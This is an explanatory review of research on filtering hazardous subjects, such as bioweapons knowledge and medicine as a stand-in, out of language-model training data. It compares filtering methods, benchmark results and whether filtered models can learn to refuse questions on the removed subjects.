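# Filtering several hazardous subjects out of a language model's training data: the limits on control, and whether refusal is enough

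## What does it mean to filter a subject out of a model, and what counts as control over it?

Pretraining data filtering means removing text on a chosen subject from a language model's training data so that the model never learns the subject. Developers use it for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid's computers. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that most leading AI laboratories already filter in some basic form. The more familiar safeguard is to let the model learn everything and then train it to decline certain questions.

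A developer who removes several subjects may want the model to respond differently to each. It might flatly refuse a question about nerve agents, but refer someone who asks about handling viruses to a biosafety officer. Early evidence suggests that a filtered model can learn to refuse questions on all the removed subjects, but cannot tell those subjects apart reliably enough to respond to each differently.

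### From next-token prediction to refusal

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts the next token at every position in an enormous collection of text. After "the nurse reached for the", it might give "needle" a probability of 0.1 and "piano" a probability close to zero. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, slightly in whatever direction lowers the loss, then repeats this on more text.

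A language model is trained to predict text, and it learns medicine because medical knowledge helps to predict medical text. Its loss on medical text is therefore a rough measure of how much medicine it has learned. A model that predicts medical articles badly has probably learned little medicine.

Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations that turn a raw text predictor into a chat assistant. Refusal training is fine-tuning on requests paired with refusals. The developer usually also includes ordinary requests with ordinary answers, since a model trained only on refusals may start to refuse everything.

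### Dropping documents and dropping words

Anyone who filters has to decide what goes and what stays. The forget set holds the subjects that the developer wants the model not to know, and the retain set holds those it should keep. (Researchers also use the two terms for the texts themselves. In *ConceptGuard* (2026), a test for methods that remove knowledge from a finished model, the forget set is 2,583 harmful examples and the retain set is as many benign ones on the same concepts.)

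Researchers have to choose where a subject's boundary lies, and the choice is sometimes slightly odd. Rathi and Radford put medicine in the forget set and biology in the retain set. Their "medicine" includes symptoms, treatments, virology, neurology and human physiology, but leaves out psychiatry, epidemiology and cosmetic surgery. They based this definition largely on the topics of the medical exams they planned to test their models on.

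Take one sentence from a web page: "The ward was quiet, so the nurse could insert the catheter before lunch." Suppose that a classifier, a small program that sorts text into categories, flags the words "insert the catheter" as medical. (Rathi and Radford wanted theirs to catch the whole phrase in a case like this, since "catheter" alone would miss the procedure.)

Document filtering keeps or removes whole documents. A filter for medicine therefore removes unrelated text, such as a description of lunch, from pages it classifies as medical, and leaves mentions of a catheter in pages it doesn't. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a document filter for biological hazards. It first checks each document against a list of suspect terms, then uses a classifier to determine whether to remove those containing two or more. The stricter version removes all of those documents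 without using the classifier.

Token filtering acts only on the flagged words within a page. Part of the motivation is that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, unexpectedly learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training text. If a model can learn from such scraps, a filter that keeps mostly harmless pages may let through a good deal of hazardous material, while one that drops every page containing any will also discard a lot of harmless text.

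There are two ways to drop a word. Loss masking leaves the word on the page but takes it out of the sum that training tries to lower:

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $m_t$ is 0 if the classifier flagged that token and 1 otherwise. The model isn't trained to produce "catheter", but the word is still in its input when it predicts "before lunch". Removal uses the same mask and also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so the word never appears in the model's input.

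| Treatment | What the model reads | What it practises predicting |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | The whole sentence | Every word |
| Document filtering, page flagged | Nothing | Nothing |
| Loss masking | The whole sentence | Every word except "insert the catheter" |
| Removal | The ward was quiet, so the nurse could ■ ■ ■ before lunch. | Every word except the three blanks |

Masking keeps the text coherent, but the model may form some idea of what a catheter is from the surrounding words. Removal prevents that but leaves the text full of gaps.

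### What a linear probe can show

Much of the evidence about control comes from looking inside models. At each layer, a model turns every token into a list of numbers, its activations. The list has 448 entries in the smallest models that Rathi and Radford filtered and 2,048 in the largest. A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher fits to those numbers to find out whether they carry a given distinction. Alain and Bengio introduced the tool in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). It computes

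$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $W$ and $b$ are numbers that the researcher fits on labelled examples, and $g$ turns the result into a category. For two categories this amounts to looking for one flat cut through the space of activations, with medical tokens on one side and all others on the other side. The model itself does not change.

When the probe scores well, the activations contain the distinction, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, points out that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later part of the model uses.

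A poor score is harder to interpret, and it matters more here because the claim that filtered models cannot tell removed subjects apart rests on poor scores. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) observes that the information may be either missing or present in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. Researchers can also get a poor score by testing for the wrong distinction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example, a small model trained on records of Othello games. Probes for white against black stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, which made the model's knowledge of the board look weak. Probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%, because the model represented the board from the point of view of whoever was to move.

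A probe also uses only the model's current activations. Fine-tuning can change these, so a distinction that a probe fails to find might still emerge with further training. Poor probe scores are evidence against finer control, but they fall far short of proving it impossible.

### Why the studies use harmless stand-ins

Hardly any published work filters real weapons knowledge, partly because of the cost of training models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, which are too weak to show such abilities even with nothing filtered out. Medicine is a workable substitute because it has established exams and is closely related to biology, which a good filter should leave in the data.

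The other reason is that a public test of weapons knowledge would itself be a hazard. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, dealt with this by sorting knowledge into three levels. The lowest is ordinary science, such as what mitochondria do, and the highest includes things like a recipe for smallpox. The benchmark's questions come from the middle level, which includes reverse genetics (methods for reconstructing a virus), and they test precursors, neighbours or components of the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues set out to make their models fail the biology part, WMDP-Bio, which has about 1,200 multiple-choice questions. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language account from the research group behind the project, explains that the team could be fairly open about its data and results because the questions are not dangerous in themselves.

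A low score on such a test suggests that a model lacks what it would need to help with a weapon, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it could help, since it may still be unable to put the facts together. Models can also get some questions right without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 25% for blind guessing, so they also tested on the 868 questions that remained after they removed those other models could guess from the answer options alone.

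Findings about control on stand-in subjects also may not apply to hazardous ones. Rathi and Radford tested whether filtered models can tell neurology from infectious disease, two branches of the same removed subject that share a lot of vocabulary. Virology and network intrusion have far less in common, so a model that confuses the two medical fields might be better at telling those apart.

### Three abilities inside the word "control"

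Suppose a developer removes virology and network intrusion from a model's training data and keeps everything else. The developer wants the model to send virology questions to a biosafety officer, decline questions about intrusion, and answer questions about cooking as usual. People would call all three behaviors "controlling the model", but each requires a separate ability.

The model has to tell removed subjects from kept ones, or it will refuse the cookery question or try to answer questions on the removed subjects. Rathi and Radford report that filtered models can do this nearly as well as unfiltered ones. Researchers can also measure this ability from behaviour alone. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) defines refusal selectivity as one minus the ratio of the refusal rate on harmless questions to the refusal rate on hazardous ones. A model that refuses 90% of hazardous questions and 9% of harmless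 ones scores 0.9, while one that refuses both at the same rate scores 0.

It also has to tell removed subjects from one another, which it may fail to do even if it can recognize that a subject is missing. Someone who knows neither Finnish nor Hungarian can see that a page is not in English without knowing which of the two it is in. A model can have a refusal selectivity of 1, the best possible score, and still fail completely to tell removed subjects apart, because the measure groups all hazardous questions together. Rathi and Radford found token-filtered models much weaker than unfiltered ones at making this distinction.

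Finally, the model has to act differently on each removed subject. This requires a signal that separates the subjects, but the signal alone is not enough. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), two quite different directions in a model's activations sorted its failures in medical question answering into three types about equally well, with 51.2% and 51.5% accuracy against roughly 34% for a random control. So knowing that the types were distinguishable did not settle which direction to adjust to change the model's behaviour.

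A model that can only tell removed subjects from kept ones allows refusal-only control, in which it is trained to give the same refusal to everything removed. Fine-grained control, in which the model behaves differently for different removed subjects, needs all three abilities. Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering does not allow fine-grained control. This is a reasonable inference from their measurements of how well probes could sort the subjects, but they did not test it directly by training a filtered model to give two removed subjects different responses.

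### Refusal over knowledge, refusal over ignorance

If refusal is all the control a developer gets, it matters a great deal what lies underneath it.

In an ordinary model, the whole safeguard depends on refusal. *Mark, Don't Erase* describes plain refusal training as changing the model's behaviour while leaving the hazardous knowledge in its weights. O'Brien and colleagues cite a remark by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain intact. Anyone who gets past the wrapper, with a cleverly worded prompt (a jailbreak) or a little more fine-tuning, gets the knowledge.

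A filtered model should have little hazardous knowledge for a refusal to withhold. EleutherAI gives the example of a model that does not know how to make a bomb, which would be of little help to a bomb-maker even if it never refused a question about bombs. When Rathi and Radford asked one of their filtered models how adults usually get botulism, a form of food poisoning, it answered that the causes were bullying, peer pressure and social media. Refusal training on a model like this mostly keeps users from getting confident nonsense. If the refusal fails, the nonsense is bad for a worried patient who takes it for advice, but that is a much smaller failure than giving an attacker a working recipe.

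A model may refuse a question because it cannot answer or because it should not, and the two kinds of refusal can look identical from the outside. They may also be partly alike inside the model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured, for each kind, the shift in activations between a question that the model refuses and a closely matched one that it answers. At the layer where the two shifts agreed best, their similarity was 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means the same direction. Probes fitted to safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but probes fitted to knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, so the two kinds are not interchangeable. The study did not test filtering, and many of its unanswerable questions were about things that do not exist, so the result does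 not directly apply to a model with a whole subject missing. It does suggest that the wording of a refusal is poor evidence of what the model knows.

Two questions remain. The first is why finer control fails in a filtered model, and how sure anyone can be that it does. The second is whether refusal is enough if it is the only response available for every removed subject. Rathi and Radford give a narrow yes to the second. They write that the coarse distinction is "sufficient for refusal training", because the model only has to refuse when it has no answer. Whether a uniform refusal is also a sufficient safeguard depends on who is asking, what they already have, and what is lost by turning away people with a good reason to ask.

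## How completely does filtering remove a subject, and what else does it take?

Filtering backs up a model's refusals only to the extent that it leaves the model ignorant of the subject. Three studies have measured what a filtered model still knows about the removed subject and what it loses elsewhere. Rathi and Radford removed medicine, and O'Brien and colleagues removed biological hazards. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from models at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. All three found that filtering works, but one reports a 7000-fold setback and another a drop of three points on an exam, partly because they used different measures.

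### Finding the text to remove

A filter has to process the whole training corpus, often hundreds of billions of tokens, so it can use only a little compute on each token. The models that best judge whether a passage is hazardous need far too much compute to run on that much text. The usual solution is to have one of these models label a sample, then use the labels to train a classifier that needs much less compute.

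The first step of O'Brien and colleagues' filter takes even less computing power, almost none, because it only looks for terms on a list. To make the list, they had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on biothreat subjects, and kept 6,178 terms that were common in those papers and less common in general biology. The list caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test, but once the test included ordinary web pages, only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The second step, a classifier, checks only the flagged documents. The team set its threshold at 0.0105, so it removes any document with a passage that it scores as having more than about a 1% chance of being hazardous.

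The models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text in the main stage, then on 50 billion tokens with more science and more worked questions in the final stage. The list alone removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the final one. Adding the classifier lowered the final-stage figure to 4.96%. Building the two-step filter and running it on all the data took 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² used to train the model. About half of the filtering operations went to generating artificial training examples for the classifier.

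Rathi and Radford had a harder labelling problem, because they wanted to remove single words and nobody has a stock of web pages with every medical word marked. They got their labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of separate features, many of which become active on one recognisable topic. The procedure went as follows:

1. They took an existing sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, and had a language model describe each of its roughly 16,000 features in words.
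2. A second language model picked out the medical descriptions. After they discarded the features whose descriptions fitted badly, 600 remained.
3. They labelled a token medical if at least two of the 600 features were far above their average on it (four standard deviations). One feature was not enough, since some of them also respond to things like biochemistry.
4. They then extended the label to any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature was active at all, and repeated this until nothing changed. This is how "insert the" can pick up the label along with "catheter".

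Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus was infeasible, so they used these labels to fit a linear probe to a smaller model of 224 million parameters. The smaller model uses the text on both sides of a word, since "virus" can belong to virology or computer security depending on what comes next.

To score classifiers, both Rathi and Radford and Chen and colleagues used the F1 score:

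$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of flagged items that belong to the subject, and recall, $R$, is the share of the subject's items that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 1. The small medical classifier scored 0.894 on web pages, whereas Rathi and Radford got 0.812 from a larger general-purpose model.

Chen and colleagues found that a classifier with a good F1 score does not always make a good filter. They had no labelled documents, so they made some by having Claude answer harmless science questions and hazardous ones. The best classifier on these documents was Claude 3.5 Sonnet working from written rules, with an F1 of 0.96, followed by a small fine-tuned model with 0.94. Only the small model was efficient enough to scan the corpus. When they added Sonnet as a second check, the model trained on the filtered data had slightly more weapons knowledge,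 not less. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents. Rathi and Radford, who tested on real pages, did find that better classifiers made better filters when each removed 20% of tokens.

### The compute slowdown

The most striking number in this literature is Rathi and Radford's 7000×, which they derive from the model's loss on medical text. Few people could say whether a rise in loss from 2.6 to 3.2 is a lot, so they convert the rise into training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. They do this by estimating how little compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly.

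Researchers first train unfiltered models of several sizes and record each one's compute and its loss on medical text. On a log-log plot, the points lie roughly along a straight line. For a filtered model trained with compute $C_f$, they then find the compute $C_b$ at which this line reaches the same loss.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unfiltered model reaches a medical loss of 4.0 with 1 unit of compute and 2.56 with 10,000 units, while a filtered model reaches only 3.2 with 10,000 units. On a logarithmic scale, 3.2 is halfway between 4.0 and 2.56, because 4.0 × 0.8 = 3.2 and 3.2 × 0.8 = 2.56. The matching compute is therefore halfway between 1 and 10,000, also on a logarithmic scale, which is 100 units. By this measure, an unfiltered model trained with 100 units would perform as well on medical text as the filtered model trained with 10,000.

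Rathi and Radford define the slowdown as $C_b / C_f$, which is below 1 whenever filtering works, but their "7000×" slowdown is the inverse of this ratio. In the invented example, the ratio is 100/10,000, or 0.01, which would be a 100× slowdown.

In Rathi and Radford's largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, token removal gave a slowdown of over 7000× and document filtering about 30×. Both figures grew with model size, because extra compute improves an unfiltered model at medicine faster than a filtered one. The trend is encouraging for developers of much larger models, but applying it to those models is an extrapolation. Rathi and Radford suggest that it could reverse, because very capable models might learn a good deal from the few passages the filter misses.

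The 7000 figure also shouldn't be taken too literally, and "thousands" is safer. When developers increase a model's size and its training data together, as they did here, compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. One 7000th of the compute for a 1.8-billion-parameter model would therefore train a model of about 22 million parameters. The main series starts at 61 million, so the figure probably depends on extending the unfiltered line below its smallest model.

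Judging token filtering by loss is also slightly circular. The method never trains the model to produce medical words, and the test then measures how badly the model predicts medical text. Part of the rise in loss might come from lack of practice with the words themselves, which is one reason to look at exam results as well.

### What the exams add

Rathi and Radford tested their 1.8-billion-parameter models on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. With either document or token filtering, the models scored around chance on both, although document filtering has a slowdown of 30× and token filtering has one of 7000×. The token-filtered models did somewhat worse on the US questions. Scores cannot fall much below chance, so exams can hardly distinguish a thorough filter from a rough one when a small model starts out only moderately good at medicine.

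They also trained the models to chat and asked them health questions that people often type into search engines, with Claude Sonnet 4 judging the answers. The main text and the caption to the chart of these results give different figures. In the main text, token-filtered models are 10 times less correct and 4 times less relevant and coherent than the unfiltered model. In the caption, they are up to 20 times less correct and 3 times less relevant and coherent. The main text may give a typical figure and the caption the most extreme one, but that would not explain why the main text has the larger figure for relevance and coherence. The safest reading is that correctness fell by a factor of ten or more, and relevance and coherence by a factor of three or four.

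When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, one token-filtered model described a cold as a lack of heat, usually below 10°C. The document-filtered model also gave temperature ranges for the two, but its answer also listed sneezing and congestion as possible symptoms of a cold and difficulty breathing as a possible symptom of Covid, so some medical information had survived the filtering.

Chen and colleagues report a much smaller effect. On multiple-choice questions from WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge described earlier, their unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%. They call this a 33% relative reduction, which looks wrong at first, since 30.8 is only about 9% below 33.7. But each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing scores 25%, and they count only the part of the score above that:

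$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

Filtering removes about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Measuring the loss this way is fair, but it makes the result sensitive to small errors. Each score has a margin of ±0.4 points, so the reduction could be anywhere from 25% to 41%. The unfiltered model also had rather little knowledge to begin with, so the experiment doesn't directly test how filtering affects models with a lot of it.

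O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model had learned considerably more. They tested it and two filtered models of the same size on three versions of WMDP-Bio: the full test, the 868 questions that other models could not guess from the options alone, and a version that hides the options. In the last version, the researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each possible answer and count the most probable as its choice. The table also gives scores on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, and an average over four general tests including MMLU. Guessing scores 25% in the first three columns of figures.

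| Filter | WMDP-Bio, all questions | Questions that are hard to guess | Options hidden | MMLU | Average of general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| List alone in both stages | 39.9% | 34.7% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| List alone, then list and classifier in the final stage | 41.2% | 33.9% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

O'Brien and colleagues write in their project summary that their best filters bring WMDP-Bio down to "near-random chance". That is true when the answer options are hidden, but generous for the ordinary multiple-choice questions, where the filtered models still score 9 to 16 points above chance. By Chen and colleagues' formula, the filtered models lost 42% to 46% of their advantage over guessing on the full set, which is not so far from Chen's 33%, and at least 84% with the options hidden.

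So much of the difference between the studies comes from the test. Some of the filtered models' remaining score on the multiple-choice version may come from skill at picking the most likely option, as O'Brien and colleagues also think. They also checked whether filtered models do badly because filtering removed examples of the exam format along with the biology. Extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions raised the scores of the filtered and unfiltered models by about two points each, leaving the gap between them unchanged.

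### Damage to neighbouring subjects

A classifier can detect that a passage is about a subject, but the developer wants to remove text that makes the model more capable in that subject, and the two only partly overlap. A newspaper report on an outbreak is about disease but doesn't explain how to culture a virus, while a passage on a general laboratory technique may help with work on a pathogen without naming one. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that they trained their classifier to spot medical knowledge as a stand-in for text that builds medical ability, and that some text that builds this ability probably gets past it.

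O'Brien and colleagues' list includes many ordinary scientific terms. A random sample of 100 contains "bioinformatics", Taq DNA polymerase (the standard enzyme for copying DNA in a laboratory) and Dulbecco's modified Eagle medium (a liquid in which biologists grow cells). The strict filter drops any document that contains at least two terms from the list. The team also ran the two-step filter with the classifier at a threshold of 0.5, which removed only 0.94% of the documents in the main stage, against 8.42% for the list alone. So the classifier rated about eight in nine of the documents that the list removed as more likely to be harmless than hazardous.

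The measured damage is surprisingly small given how much harmless text filtering removes. MMLU fell by 1.7 points when the team filtered with the list alone, and by 0.1 points when it also used the classifier in the final stage. In the second set-up, the team replaced the removed text with documents that the list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of scientific text roughly constant. This seems an easy remedy and may partly explain the smaller drop.

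In the table, the model trained with the gentler filter scored higher on general abilities than the unfiltered model, but the difference is probably noise. Most of it comes from a single test, guessing the last word of a passage. The unfiltered model scored 47.1% on that test in one of O'Brien and colleagues' tables and 51.9% in another.

General exams can also miss damage to subjects close to the filtered material, because most of their questions are on more distant subjects. Chen and colleagues tested for this damage with chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and found that an overly aggressive weapons filter does most of its harm there. At the threshold they chose, the drop was not significant. In their main text, Rathi and Radford report no noticeable loss on the kept subjects, but in the caption to the exam results they say that token filtering slightly reduced biology scores. It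 had no effect on more distant subjects.

Token filtering is meant to reduce this kind of damage. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of the pages in their corpus as medical, but by their own labels only half of the words on those pages were medical, so dropping the pages would remove as much non-medical text as medical text. It would also leave medical words on many of the remaining pages, since only 23% of all pages contained none. To compare the two methods, they trained 521-million-parameter models with filters of varying strictness, which removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At the same loss on medical text, the token-filtered models consistently had a lower loss on biology than the document-filtered ones.

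Medicine may be an easy case, though. If a developer filters only the most specific weapons text, a capable model might still work out part of it from the chemistry and biology that remain. Preventing that would require broader filtering, which would make the model less useful to people with an honest interest in those sciences. None of the three studies measured how much a model can reconstruct this way.

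### Errors and thresholds

Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their own labels on 11% of tokens. To find out how much such errors matter, they flipped some of its decisions at random and trained models on the data filtered this way. Flipping one decision in ten raises the error rate to about 19% rather than 21%, because a few of the flips correct existing mistakes.

The first additional classifier errors reduced the slowdown most, and later ones reduced it less. The strongest results therefore depend on a very good classifier. A classifier for medicine can learn from a distinctive vocabulary and large public archives of papers. A developer filtering a vaguer subject might get a much smaller effect.

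A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold so that it removes anything remotely suspicious. This removes nearly all of the forget set, but also much of the retain set. Rathi and Radford found that this works if the model is large enough, because a large model can learn the retained subjects from whatever text is left. But models trained on heavily filtered data were worse in every area than models of the same size trained with a lighter filter, so the developer has to either accept a weaker model or use more compute.

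Labels can be fairly crude, however. Rathi and Radford tried giving every word in a document the label of the document as a whole, and trained a token classifier on that. The filter it produced was only slightly worse than the one trained on word-by-word labels, although it fell further behind as the models grew. This matters for hazardous subjects, where a sparse autoencoder built on a small model may have few useful features. (Training methods that can cope with corpora in which most of the hazardous text has no label at all are a different approach, and come up later with removable modules.)

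Filtering also has to start early. In models of up to 521 million parameters, leaving the first 40% of training unfiltered made filtering roughly ten times less effective.

### When several subjects go at once

Each of the three studies made a single division between what to remove and what to keep. Chen and colleagues covered four kinds of weapon, but they used one classifier, which sorted text into harmful and harmless, and one combined score. None of the three studies measured how adding more forget sets affects the kept subjects.

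The closest evidence is in Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes work with the research company AE Studio on a model with a removable part for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. The researchers compared this design with data filtering in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and Anthropic reports that deleting a part removed its subject about as well as filtering would have, with no loss of general performance. But the researchers measured this by how well the models predicted text, and Anthropic gives no figure for how well a model trained with all four subjects filtered out performs on the subjects that were kept.

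Four filters as strict as O'Brien and colleagues' list would remove roughly a third of the corpus if each caught different documents, which suggests that their combined effect needs measuring. Overlap between the filters would reduce the loss, and classifiers as precise as Rathi and Radford's would reduce it much more. If the losses were spread evenly, they might barely affect a large model's performance.

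The accidental losses would not be spread evenly across subjects. Pharmacology is close to both virology and chemical weapons, so both filters would remove some of its text by mistake, and a loss too small to detect after the first filter might become obvious after the second. Replacing the lost text with harmless text from neighbouring fields also gets harder, because text that passes the virology filter may be removed by the chemistry filter. Anthropic warns that certain dual-use abilities might be so entangled with general knowledge that neither filtering nor removable parts could take them out cleanly. The more subjects a developer tries to remove, the more likely it is that one of them is of this kind.

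## Can a model be taught to refuse questions on a subject it never learned?

People will ask a filtered model about the subject it is missing, and the examples of botulism and the common cold show that it may well answer. A developer would usually prefer that it refuse. But an old objection to filtering implies that refusal should be hard to teach, because a model has to know about something to respond to it properly.

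In *Filtering vs finetuning*, Jeff Wu (2021) argued that a model trained without any racist documents may still write a decent essay defending a racist thesis, because it has read plenty of other essays and the user's request states the thesis. Wu preferred to leave the racist text in and then fine-tune the model to argue against the thesis. He compared this to raising a child, who needs to learn about racism and how to combat it. He also expected filtering to work less well as models got better at generalising.

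Some of this doesn't apply to weapons. A request for a racist essay supplies much of what the model needs to write it, but a request for a nerve agent doesn't supply the chemistry. Wu also wanted more than a refusal. A model has to understand a thesis to argue well against it, but it can refuse a question if it just recognises the topic. So the objection matters here if a model that never learned a subject can't recognise it.

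### Evidence from toxic language

The main support for the objection comes from studies of toxic language. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, filtered toxic text out of two standard training corpora. Models trained on the filtered corpora produced less toxic text but were worse at identifying it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, offered an explanation. A model has to represent more features than it has dimensions to put them in, so some features end up pointing in similar directions. They measured this with an entanglement score:

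$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is the unit vector in the direction of feature $i$. A score near 1 means that some other feature lies along almost the same line, so suppressing one will disturb the other. In a toy network with 4 dimensions and 12 features, a feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest, and became less entangled as the data included more of it. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model that has seen little of it will have no direction for toxicity that a developer can suppress without disturbing other features.

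Li and colleagues then trained language models of about a billion parameters on cleaned web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. They kept the amount of clean text fixed and raised 4chan's share of the total from 0 to 25%. Linear probes for toxicity did better on the model with the most 4chan text than on the model with none, but only by about one percentage point on average. They put more weight on the best few probes because steering, their preferred method of control, uses only the 30 parts of the model where probes do best. Steering shifts the model's activations away from toxicity as it generates text.

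The table shows how toxic the models' completions were on a scale from 0 to 100, using prompts from a standard test set.

| Method of control | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

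The model trained with 4chan text starts out more toxic than the one trained without it and ends up less toxic under every method, but the size of the gain varies widely. Steering gains the most, as expected, because it relies on a clean direction for toxicity. Refusal training is normally a form of supervised fine-tuning, where the gain was under two points. The comparison is indirect, because the fine-tuning used general instruction data rather than examples of how to handle toxic requests.

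Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, came closer to testing refusals. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. They then gave all the models the same kind of safety training and fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which tends to weaken refusals. After this, the model trained on unselected text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the one trained only on text that scored 0 complied with 43.8%. They think the second model did worse because it had never seen unsafe material and so hadn't learned how to respond to it.

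That is possible, but a five-point difference after an extra round of training is modest evidence. The test measured how well refusals survive unrelated fine-tuning, not whether the model can learn to refuse. Such strict selection also loses a lot of harmless information, as Maini and colleagues acknowledge, so the model may have been weaker overall.

The remedy didn't require putting the worst text back. Adding educational rewrites of the moderately harmful text reduced compliance to 33.6%. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses requests based on the most harmful text brought it to 25.1%, and adding articles on why such things are wrong brought it to 20.0%. A developer who filters out text on nerve agents could perhaps do something similar by removing the chemistry but keeping text about their dangers and the treaties that ban them.

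### Refusing medical questions

Rathi and Radford tested recognition and refusal separately. For recognition, they fitted linear probes to tell medical tokens from non-medical ones. The probes did only slightly worse on filtered models than on unfiltered ones. The gap was largest for small token-filtered models and closed as the models grew.

The choice of text makes the probes' result more convincing. The labelled tokens came from the same corpus as those for the filter's own classifier, and about three-quarters of that corpus is academic papers and books, including chemistry preprints and a philosophy encyclopedia. So the probes had to separate medicine from other technical writing as well as from everyday prose. But a token's activations nearly always carry some information about which word it is, so a probe can score fairly well just by learning which words are medical. Running the same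 probe on an untrained network would show how much of the score comes from this.

To test refusal, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest chat-trained models on two sets of examples. One set paired each of the search-engine health questions described earlier with a one-sentence refusal. The other paired general requests from a public dataset called Alpaca with ordinary answers. They chose Alpaca because its requests are phrased much like the health questions, which makes it harder for a model to tell the two sets apart by style alone, and they removed its medical questions. They repeated the training with three random seeds, then tested the models on new questions from both sets, using Claude Sonnet 4 to judge which responses were refusals.

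In another variant, the model produces one special refusal token instead of a sentence. Results for both variants are below. "Baseline" means the unfiltered model after the same refusal training.

| Filter | Refusing in a sentence | Refusing with one token |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | Refuses health questions about twice as often as the baseline, with no notable increase on general requests | Refuses health questions much more often than the baseline |
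| Loss masking | Refuses health questions slightly less often than the baseline, and does not refuse general requests | About level with the baseline |
| Document filtering | Refuses general requests almost as often as health questions | Slightly behind the baseline, with few refusals of general requests |

The strong form of the objection is wrong, at least for medicine, because token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions despite knowing very little about the subject.

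Rathi and Radford's further conclusion, that token filtering makes this kind of control easier, is less secure. If token removal doubled the refusal rate, the baseline refused at most about half of the questions, even though it had just been trained on questions of exactly this kind. An unfiltered model can presumably learn to refuse health questions more reliably than that. The baseline may have had too little fine-tuning, and the gap might shrink or disappear with more examples or training.

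The result for document filtering is also hard to interpret. In the sentence version, its refusal selectivity (which is 0 when a model refuses harmless and hazardous questions equally often) would be close to 0. In the one-token version, most of the false refusals disappear. If the model couldn't tell a health question from a request for a poem, changing the form of the refusal shouldn't have helped. It seems more likely that the model could recognise medicine but had trouble learning when to produce the sentence.

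### Familiar and unfamiliar words

Rathi and Radford suggest that toxicity and medicine give such different results because the models are solving different problems. Most words in a toxic sentence also appeared many times in harmless sentences in the model's training data, so the model has to identify how the writer is using them. A question about an arterial thrombus contains words that a token-filtered model has hardly been trained on. To refuse it, the model only needs to detect that the words are unfamiliar, which is much easier.

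The advantage in refusal appeared only with removal, which fits the idea that the model responds to unfamiliar words. The main difference between the two filtered models is that training had exposed the loss-masked model to medical words, whereas the model trained with removal had almost never seen them. The loss-masked model's results also count against the obvious rival explanation, that a filtered model refuses more readily because refusal training doesn't have to override a good answer. That model was also ignorant of medicine, yet it refused slightly less often than the baseline.

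Rathi and Radford also cite their finding about neurology and infectious disease, which probes would struggle to separate if both mainly registered as unfamiliar.

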